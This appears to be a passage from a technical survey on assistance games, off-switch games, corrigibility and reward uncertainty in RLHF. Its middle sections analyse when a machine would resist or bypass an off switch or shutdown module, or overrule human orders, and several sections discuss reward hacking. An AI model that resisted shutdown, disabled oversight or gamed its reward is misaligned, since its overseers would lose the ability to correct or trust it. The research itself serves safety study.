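Milli and Dragan compared a robot that assumed people were teaching it with one that interpreted their actions literally. They used recordings of 60 people moving through grids in which each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a penalty. Everyone earned points for their own moves, but people in the teaching group also earned whatever a learner would earn after watching them. The robot that assumed teaching inferred rewards significantly less accurately from people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did from teachers. Even with teachers, it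 did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference wasn't significant.

One reason may be that people differ. The teaching model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. In a simulation with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed people were teaching fell to 90%. That is still higher than the literal robot's, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways the simulation left out.

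Giving the robot a model that predicted people better didn't help. Milli and Dragan point out that a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse at inferring goals. For example, an error that affects every goal's predictions equally makes prediction worse but cancels in Bayes' rule, while a smaller error that favours one goal can distort the inference.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects people to teach it gives them more control, whether or not its model is accurate. This is true in the block example, where someone who knows the convention can get either shape from this robot but only the tall one from the ordinary robot. The advantage is greatest for regular users, who have time to learn the convention.

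### An assistant that helps build houses

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for small sets of goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in Minecraft with over $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The building space is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Each correct placement or removal earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

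A widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, learned to build almost nothing. At the start of training, most of the assistant's blocks are wrong, and the shared reward is noisy because it also depends on what the person does. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. Its neural network takes the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each type of block in each cell of the finished house
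- a probability for each action the person might take next
- a list of promising actions for the assistant
- an estimate of the reward still to come

A tree search, adapted from the AlphaZero program for chess and Go, uses these outputs to compare sequences of moves. It averages the reward for each move over the predicted goals, so it plans with a learned approximation to the posterior. If a block is correct with probability $q$, placing it earns $q - (1-q) = 2q-1$ on average. Ignoring later consequences, the assistant should therefore leave a cell alone until it is more than 50% sure of the block.

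Working with the same simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and the best PPO version built 7%. After training, the assistant did just as well without the search, so the improvement came from better training rather than extra computation during the game.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight human models. Two that simply maximised reward finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Assistants trained with these two models did worst. The researchers got the best results with a model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions from five people, and which finished 26% in the same time. When this model simulated the person, the number of blocks the person had to place or remove fell from 245 to 179 with the assistant's help. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper reduced it only to 241.

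In the study with real people, 16 participants each built a house four times: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with the imitating assistant and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After they removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

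This is good evidence that planning under uncertainty about goals can work at scale. The task was favourable, though, because participants could see the finished house as a transparent overlay and didn't have to decide what they wanted. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained the assistant with a fixed model of human behaviour, so the assistant and the model never had to develop a teaching convention together.

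### The off-switch game

People may need to stop a machine before it makes a mistake that they can't undo. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal would remove that reason. In the game, the machine can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it continue or switch it off.

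Let $U$ be the value of the plan to the person, with 0 for switching off. A person who makes no mistakes lets the plan go ahead only when $U$ is positive, so deferring is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. This is at least as much as the machine could get by choosing for itself:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

Deferring to the person's decision is like asking a question with no downside, so this is another case where information never makes a decision worse on average. Deferring is strictly better if the plan could turn out either good or bad.

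Suppose a plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting is worth $6 - 8 = -2$, stopping is worth 0 and deferring is worth 6. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.4 \times 20\,e = 6 - 14e$$

It is still the best choice as long as the person errs less than 43% of the time. But the comparison changes if the machine is 99% sure that the plan is worth +10:

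| Probability of +10 | Person's error rate | Act | Stop | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 5% | −2 | 0 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 0 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 5% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.4 |

When the person errs 5% of the time, the machine acts rather than defers once it assigns the plan more than a 97.4% probability of being good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say this is reasonable for a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, because the car has roughly correct information about what it should do and the toddler would press a big red button for no good reason.

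They also derive a formula for a person who follows the Boltzmann model. Suppose the machine's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the person lets the plan go ahead with probability $\pi(U) = 1/(1+e^{-\beta U})$. Deferring then exceeds the better of acting and stopping by

$$\Delta = \beta\sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)(1-\pi(U))] - |\mu|\, P(C)$$

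where $P(C)$ is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The subtracted term is what the machine would lose if the person overruled it at random. The other term is the benefit of the person's knowledge, and it disappears as $\sigma$ approaches zero.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends earlier work to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that, for several kinds of limited human rationality, a machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

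Designers can't solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a machine more uncertain than the evidence justified deferred more readily but was less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Whether deference lasts

A machine that learns about people will have less and less reason to defer to them. Yudkowsky's *Moral uncertainty* gives the example of a machine that values eating cake at 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at 10 if he didn't. This machine has a reason to study the assassination to find out which value is correct. In the same way, a machine unsure about human wishes could study people until it had learned everything it could from their decisions. It would then have no reason to let them switch it off. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

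Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. It gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. The AI might ask people about the colour, but it would have no reason to let them stop it from making paperclips.

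Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit a related limitation in their model, where the switch is the machine's only source of information. If the machine had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from them and then decide for itself.

A robot that has learned what people want may serve them better by sometimes overruling them. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order at each step and can follow it or do something else. They prove that a robot that acts on its posterior mean estimate of the person's preferences never does worse on average than one that obeys every order, provided its model is right. Such a robot always obeys only if the person never gives a bad order. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person, so the decline in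 obedience did the person no harm.

A second reply is that the person may know things about the situation that the machine doesn't, even after the machine has learned exactly what the person wants. If the person can see that a bridge is out, their decision to stop the car still gives the machine information. The machine has this reason to defer only while the person knows something relevant that the machine doesn't.

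Uncertainty that no human behaviour can resolve is permanent, but it gives the machine no reason to wait for a human to press a switch. Pressing a switch is itself behaviour, so if two reward functions predict exactly the same presses, the machine can't learn from a press which of them is right.

### Deference under a wrong model

The stronger objection is that the machine's certainty may be mistaken. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with a programming error. A machine can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of machines, a sign error changes the formula to $2 + 52\theta$, so the risky option appears to be worth either 2 or 54.

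A faulty machine always takes the risky option, because it rates that option higher for every value of $\theta$. Orders from the person can change its belief about $\theta$ but not its choice. A person who could otherwise always get the best outcome would lose 1.05 on average, because 5% of cases end in −50. An off switch that the machine may ignore doesn't change this result, because the faulty machine calculates a higher expected payoff from continuing.

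The theorem about deferring assumes that a machine's beliefs about the reward are correct, so it doesn't apply to this one. More observations don't correct this machine's error, because the posterior can only move towards the best of the wrong hypotheses, as Berk's result implies. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the debate over whether the machine's disobedience is a feature, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or a bug, as Carey argues.

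Milli and colleagues also worry about wrong models. Suppose a robot can drive slowly, at medium speed or fast, and every reward function it considers is a multiple of speed. Either the slowest or the fastest option is then always best, so the robot can never conclude that an order to drive at medium speed is right. In their simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the features people cared about was less obedient than it should have been and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still learned to do as well as possible.

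They conclude that designers should prefer hypothesis spaces that are too wide over ones that are too narrow. Adding features makes it more likely that an order will look sensible under some reward function. But the coffee-cup experiments suggested that extra features also make it harder to notice when one is missing.

Milli and colleagues therefore add a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks separately whether each one could be the best choice under its model. If the model often fails this check, the robot keeps obeying. The test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. Carey points out that it can miss errors in how the robot classifies actions. If the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, it may predict every order perfectly and then carry out the bad action each time. If the good action were shutting down, the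 robot would never obey the order to do so.

Carey's alternative is a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the machine. Suppose the person in the example orders the safe option and the module shuts down any machine that takes the risky one. The average outcome rises to 0.9, because working machines score 1 and faulty ones score 0. The module fails if the machine can bypass it. Compensating the machine for the reward it loses by shutting down removes most of its incentive to do so, but even a tiny benefit from avoiding the module can restore that incentive. Carey thinks a system without this weakness is feasible but doesn't provide one.

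People deciding whether to rely on a machine also have to use their own probabilities instead of the machine's. In the off-switch example, suppose the machine is 99% sure of its plan, but people know that such plans are good only 90% of the time. With an error rate of 5%, they would value acting at 7 and deferring at 8.45, so they would want the machine to defer, even though the machine would calculate that acting is better.

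*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses when a person should let a machine decide for them. Letting it make every possible decision is rational only if the person trusts its beliefs completely and its values match the person's almost perfectly. But the person can rationally let it make one kind of decision when their values match much less closely, if the machine is accurate enough or can do things the person can't.

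## Inferring preferences with language models

A machine that decides when to defer to people needs a probability distribution over what they want. The usual way of training a language model on human preferences instead produces a reward model that gives each answer a single score, which the rest of the training treats as correct. Some researchers are adding the missing distribution. Others use language models to infer the goals of the person in the conversation.

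### One score for each answer

In standard RLHF, the reward model $r$ learns to predict which of two answers $y$ and $y'$ to a request $x$ people prefer, using a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and $\beta = 1$. Developers adjust the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. This produces a point estimate, a single reward function with no record of how many others fit almost as well. Methods that vary $\beta$ to offset cognitive bias, or that learn from copied answers, also produce a single network.

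Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B in three of four comparisons. The best-fitting difference in reward is $\log 3$, or about 1.1, the same as if they had preferred A in 300 of 400. With a uniform prior over the share of choices that favour A, the 95% interval for that share is 28% to 95% after four comparisons and 71% to 79% after 400. After four comparisons there is still a 19% probability that B is the more popular answer, but the fitted reward difference does not include this uncertainty.

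The missing uncertainty matters because the language model learns to produce whatever scores highest. Suppose 100 answers are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average, so training favours the answers that the reward model overrates most. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a second, stronger reward model to stand in for human judgement. The two models' scores diverged as training went on, which is the typical sign of reward hacking.

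### Restoring the uncertainty

The most common remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models from different random starting points and take the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores for each answer. Training several large networks takes a lot of compute, so many teams train only several small output layers on one shared network. Others train several LoRA adapters, which add a small set of trainable weights to a frozen network. A third option is to switch off random parts of one network, a technique called dropout, and measure how much the score changes.

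Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, and this can distort an ensemble's estimate of uncertainty. If one member scores two answers 3 and 1 and another scores them 13 and 11, both predict the same choices, but the standard deviation of each answer's score is 7.1. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of these methods from ETH Zurich, therefore includes a training term that keeps all scores centred on zero.

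A Bayesian last layer needs only one network. It uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. A whole network usually has too many weights for this, so researchers often apply it only to the last layer, which multiplies a list of features $z$ by a list of weights. With a normal prior of variance $1/\kappa$ on each weight, the uncertainty about an answer is

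$$\sigma^2 = z^\top H^{-1} z, \qquad H = \kappa I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta z_i\,\Delta z_i^\top$$

where $\Delta z_i$ is the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the recorded choice.

Each comparison reduces uncertainty only about the weights on features in which the two answers differ. Suppose the features are length and quality of citations, $\kappa$ is 1, and the data are 400 close comparisons ($p_i = 0.5$) between answers that differ by one unit in length and not at all in citations. The standard deviation of the weight on length falls from 1 to 0.1, while the standard deviation of the weight on citations stays at 1. The method doesn't represent uncertainty about the features themselves. If the network gives real and invented citations the same features, the last layer can't distinguish them.

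*RewardUQ* tested ensembles of output layers, ensembles of adapters, dropout and a Bayesian last layer on networks with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. A method scored well if its intervals for two answers were clearly separate when it ranked them correctly and overlapped when it didn't. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but an ensemble of output layers beat it on UltraFeedback, one of the three training sets.

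The size of the network and its earlier training mattered most. Methods that keep the network frozen did much better when that network was already a reward model, but most earlier studies had not started from one. The benefit of size levelled off, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger networks. All four methods had well-calibrated bounds, but the measure penalises bounds only for being too narrow, so very wide ones would also pass. The comparison did not include training a language model on the rewards.

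### The cautious reward

Developers who have a distribution over an answer's reward still need a single number for training. RLHF usually maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

where $\pi_{ref}$ is the reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty for leaving it. In 2024, Coste and colleagues tried three ways to combine an ensemble's scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues derive all three from one principle.

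They imagine an adversary who replaces the believed distribution $p$ of an answer's reward with a worse distribution $Q$, and who pays $\lambda$ for each unit of KL divergence between them. The cautious reward is what remains after the adversary's best move:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \lambda\, D(Q \,\|\, p) \right\}$$

At the minimum, $r + \lambda \log\left(Q(r)/p(r)\right)$ has the same value for every $r$, so $Q(r) \propto p(r)\, e^{-r/\lambda}$. The adversary moves probability towards low rewards. Substituting this $Q$ gives

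$$\tilde r = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right]$$

If $p$ is a normal distribution, the expectation is $\exp\left(-\mu/\lambda + \sigma^2/(2\lambda^2)\right)$, and therefore

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}$$

Suppose a flashy answer has a mean reward of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, while a plain one has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the cautious rewards are $3 - 2 = 1$ for the flashy answer and $2 - 0.125 = 1.875$ for the plain one. If the reference model was equally likely to give either answer, training on the mean rewards would raise the flashy answer's share to 73%, while training on the cautious rewards would lower it to 29%. The flashy answer has the higher cautious reward once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.875.

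When $\lambda$ is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and the cautious reward equals the mean. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, changes become free and the cautious reward falls to the worst case, which for an ensemble is its lowest score. The normal approximation breaks down there. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 4 and the other two score it −1:

| $\lambda$ | Exact cautious reward | Normal approximation |
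|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −1.44 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −19.2 |

In the last two rows, the approximation is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because it is hard to estimate much about a distribution beyond its mean and variance from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71% with five members.

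Bayes' rule alone doesn't justify the penalty for uncertainty. By Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, a system that trusts its posterior should plan with the mean. Hahami and colleagues show that one standard way of writing RLHF as Bayesian inference gives $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\lambda)$, which rewards uncertainty. The argument for a penalty is that the posterior may be wrong, and training pushes the model towards answers whose reward the posterior overestimates.

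The formula helps only if $\sigma$ measures real uncertainty, and an ensemble's $\sigma$ can miss errors its members share. If five reward models learn from the same comparisons, in which longer answers usually won, all five may overrate a padded answer by the same amount. Then $\sigma$ is zero and no value of $\lambda$ lowers the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2024 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, partly because members can make the same errors. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, and they gave the adversary and the reference model the same $\lambda$ only for simplicity.

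### Tests against reward hacking

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how one unreliable score can distort training. A user asks for a brief, practical tip, and the language model writes four answers. The reward model gives a concise, useful answer 8 points and a long, repetitive one full of bold type 20 points. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, subtracts the group's mean score of 9 and divides by its standard deviation of about 6.6. This gives the concise answer −0.15 and the repetitive one +1.66, so the language model learns to write padded answers.

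Pan and colleagues train the reward model to predict an interval for each score, and use held-out ratings to set the width so that the interval contains the true rating at least 90% of the time. They then multiply each answer's result by

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + n_i^2}$$

where $n_i^2$ is the variance that answer $i$'s interval implies, and $s^2$ is the variance of the group's scores after subtracting the average of the $n_i^2$. A very wide interval brings the factor close to zero, which removes most of the push towards padding. It doesn't repair the other half of the mistake, because the method still subtracts the plain mean of 9 and the concise answer still counts as below average.

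The published results measure how well the new reward model predicts ratings, not reward hacking. On UltraFeedback, the model explained 79% of the variation in ratings among the half of the answers it was surest about. The best competing method explained 77%, and an ordinary reward model explained 56% on a random half. Pan and colleagues leave wider tests of language-model training to future work. The 90% guarantee also assumes that answers resemble those in the held-out set, but a language model's answers gradually become less like them during training.

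*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models exploited its reward model substantially less than they exploited strong alternatives. The model puts a probability distribution on both the features of an answer and their weights. It also requires them to be non-negative and encourages most of them to be close to zero, so that incidental features such as length have less influence. Because the model differs from a standard reward model in both its sparse features and its uncertainty, the comparison doesn't show how much the uncertainty contributed.

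### When people want different things

Collecting more comparisons reduces a reward model's uncertainty but doesn't resolve disagreements between people. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't available to the reward model, such as who is judging and what they care about. Pooling the judgements of people with different aims is similar to holding an election.

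Suppose people compare three answers to a risky request: A complies, B refuses and explains why, and C refuses bluntly. Sixty per cent of the judges care about helpfulness and rank them A, B, C. The rest care about harm and rank them B, C, A. If every pair appears equally often, the answers win these shares of their comparisons:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
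| A: complies | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: refuses and explains | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C: refuses bluntly | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards satisfy one equation for each answer $i$:

$$\sum_{j \ne i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that $i$ wins against $j$. The answer with the most predicted wins has the highest reward, so the reward model ranks answers by their average share of wins. Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda count. Here it puts B first. If the developers had left the blunt refusal out of the data, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40 and the reward model would have favoured complying. The count also ignores how much is at stake, so someone who finds a refusal slightly annoying has as much influence as someone whom compliance would seriously harm.

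Distributional preference learning predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. Developers can treat a wide distribution as a sign that some context may be missing. They can also train the language model to score well at a low percentile of the distribution, such as the tenth, which favours answers that few people would strongly dislike. It is an open question when such a method estimates the distribution correctly. One comparison per person cannot distinguish a population in which 60% always choose A from one in which everybody chooses A 60% of the time.

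Newer reward models can adapt to a particular group. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, give the reward model some example comparisons along with each new pair of answers. It returns a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown probability, over the chance that someone who shares the examples' standard would prefer the first answer. A training penalty of weight $w$ keeps this distribution close to uniform. For a single observed preference, the ideal output has a mean of

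$$\frac{1 + 1/w}{2 + 1/w}$$

which is 0.67 for $w = 1$ and 0.94 for $w = 1/16$, whereas an ordinary reward model would push the probability towards 1. The penalty shrinks as the number of examples grows. On the benchmark RM-Bench, more examples raised the accuracy from 60.5% to 70.8%.

### Inferring a language model's own objective

Bayesian IRL can also treat a language model as the agent with the unknown reward function. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tested this on models whose training reward they knew. They used RLHF with a toxicity classifier to teach small language models to avoid toxic text. For each prompt, they collected a continuation of about 20 tokens from both the trained model and the original, and treated the trained model's as the preferred one. They modeled the reward as a weighted sum of features from the model's hidden layers. They used variational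 inference to estimate a posterior over the weights in five rounds of data, with each round's posterior serving as the prior for the next.

The inferred reward was higher for the trained model's continuation 75% of the time for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. It was higher for a non-toxic text than for a toxic one in 83% of random pairs for the 1B model and 92% for the 8B model. In a second test, where the known objective was helpfulness, the inferred reward was higher for the trained model's continuation 73% of the time for both models.

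Bou and colleagues also used the posterior variance of the inferred reward to detect prompts into which they had inserted irrelevant keywords. With it, they could identify the affected text in 86 to 88% of random pairs, while the classifier's toxicity score did little better than chance.

They also retrained the original model using the mean inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to write fragments such as "Edit. And", which are nontoxic but make no sense. The rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the classifier itself did, and the text stayed fluent.

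Bou and colleagues treat a shrinking posterior as evidence that the ambiguity is disappearing. They measure its volume by the log-determinant of its covariance, which fell from −196 with one round of inference to −897 with five. Yet the reward's accuracy in predicting preferences dropped slightly, from 76.0% to 75.2%. Its accuracy in separating toxic from non-toxic texts rose from 80% to 83% of pairs, a small gain for such a large contraction. Exact Bayesian updating also gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so splitting them up can't by itself make an objective more identifiable.

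A linear reward model's posterior can narrow just as much when the evidence conflicts as when it agrees. For a single weight with a prior variance of 1 and 100 comparisons between texts that differ by one unit in the feature, the Laplace formula gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.49 if all 100 comparisons favour the feature and 0.20 if they split evenly. In the second case, the posterior settles on a weight near zero, as Berk's theorem implies, even if people strongly favour the feature in some contexts and strongly disfavour it in others.

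Bou and colleagues name several limits: their reward is linear, the features are fixed, a classifier stands in for human judgement, and the largest model has 8 billion parameters. Comparing a trained model with its original also reveals only what the training changed, so it can't detect aims that the two models share.

### Inferring a user's goals

A reward model describes what people in general prefer, but an assistant also has to work out what its current user is trying to do. As in REVOIR, the hypotheses about the user's goals can be sentences. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu et al., 2025) extends assistance games to goals that nobody listed in advance and that change during the conversation. A user might start with "buy cake ingredients", refine this to a vanilla cake for 12, and then rule out dairy. In the paper's model, the user has a set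 of goals that can grow or shrink, and the reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied.

The GOOD method uses a language model to propose goals, remove those that no longer fit, and rank the rest. In the probabilistic version, the language model compares sets of goals two at a time and judges which is more likely given the dialogue. Each set gets points for its wins and losses, and these points are the parameters of a Beta distribution over its true win rate. The assistant acts on sets whose distributions have a high mean and a low variance.

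These numbers are not a posterior over goals. Each set has its own win rate, so the rates don't add up to 1 and several rival interpretations can all score highly. The variance depends on the number of comparisons, not on how much the user has said. With 8 points for wins and 2 for losses, the standard deviation is 0.12, and running the same comparisons again would lower it to 0.09 without any new evidence from the user.

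Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the 20 candidates included the right answer, pairwise comparison ranked it first every time, while asking a language model directly succeeded 56 to 63% of the time. When the language model had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison succeeded only 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods, so the difficulty was in generating the true goal as a candidate.

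In simulated grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that relied on the conversation or a summary of it, though GOOD cost somewhat more. Language models played the users and scored most of the results. Human judges in a small study ranked the methods in much the same order.

A person's actions can help clarify an ambiguous request. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that helps a person cook. Someone who asks for a sweet, healthy breakfast and fetches oats and fruit may be making porridge or a parfait, so the robot can ask whether the dish should be warm or chilled. Their method, BALI, uses a language model to list plausible dishes and score how well each fits the person's words and actions. BALI then plans a few steps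 ahead.

BALI asks a question when the entropy of its belief, as a fraction of the maximum possible, exceeds a cost that is high just after the last question and then falls. This rule takes account of interruptions but not of what a mistake would cost. In 967 simulated cooking sessions where the robot had no list of recipes, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Steps with the right goal ranked first | Extra steps per session |
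|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 49.8% | 11.8 |
| GOOD | 56.7% | 13.4 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small language model | 75.2% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions, larger language model | 78.9% | 3.1 |

Without questions, BALI identified the goal only slightly more often than GOOD but wasted far fewer steps, perhaps because GOOD doesn't plan ahead. Most of the improvement in identifying the goal came when the robot could ask questions, which it did about twice per session. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials with real people. In one, a person asked for something healthy, and the robot asked whether to use the pan or the bowl. When the person answered "the bowl", the robot helped make a salad but also poured in oil the person didn't want.

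### Whether language models update as Bayes' rule requires

GOOD and BALI both rely on a language model's judgement of how well a goal fits the evidence. A Bayesian observer inferring a fixed goal multiplies the likelihoods of the observations, so their order can't affect the conclusion. *Everything Is Prediction* reports that language models only partly pass tests of whether they behave this way, because their predictions change with the order of the examples.

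In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied belief updating directly. In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and then sees which flight the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so there are at most 625 possible sets of preferences, and an ideal Bayesian assistant can update its beliefs about them after every round.

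Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a language model on the ideal assistant's recommendations and another on the flights the users wanted. The first copy's training answers included mistakes, since even an ideal assistant has to guess in the early rounds. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the first copy still came closer to Bayesian behaviour. For Gemma-2 9B, an open model from 2024, the first copy agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the second copy and about a third, or chance, for the model without fine-tuning.

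One likely reason is that the ideal assistant's answers depend only on the evidence. Suppose 100 conversations begin in the same way, and 60 of the users turn out to want the cheap flight. The true answers then differ between users whom the model can't yet tell apart. The ideal assistant recommends the cheap flight in all 100, which shows the model much more clearly what the evidence supports. However, the 84% partly reflects how the model was trained, since the test measures agreement with the same assistant that supplied the training answers.

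Other results suggest that the first copy learned more than a list of good recommendations. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the ideal assistant's second choice and 17% to its last, compared with 48% and 26% for the other copy. Both copies did equally well when Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the first four rounds, so the training appears to have removed the sensitivity to order, at least in this task.

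Tsvilodub and colleagues also looked for the belief inside the network by training simple linear readouts, called probes, to recover the ideal assistant's probabilities from the hidden layers. The belief became readable in the middle layers of both copies, and the probes recovered it more accurately from the copy with Bayesian training. The researchers found nothing similar in the untrained model.

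A belief that can be read from a network may still have no effect on its answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues inserted a different prior into the copy with Bayesian training, and its recommendations shifted somewhat, but no single layer or word position accounted for the effect. The copy trained on true answers held more information about the user than it used in its recommendations. Giving it the other copy's beliefs made it more Bayesian but didn't close the gap between the two, which suggests that it was also worse at turning a belief into a choice.

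The flight task is easier than inferring a real user's wishes. The user always picks the best flight by a fixed rule, so each choice rules out the preferences that contradict it. The features and their possible weights are also known in advance, unlike the goals that GOOD has to find in an open conversation.
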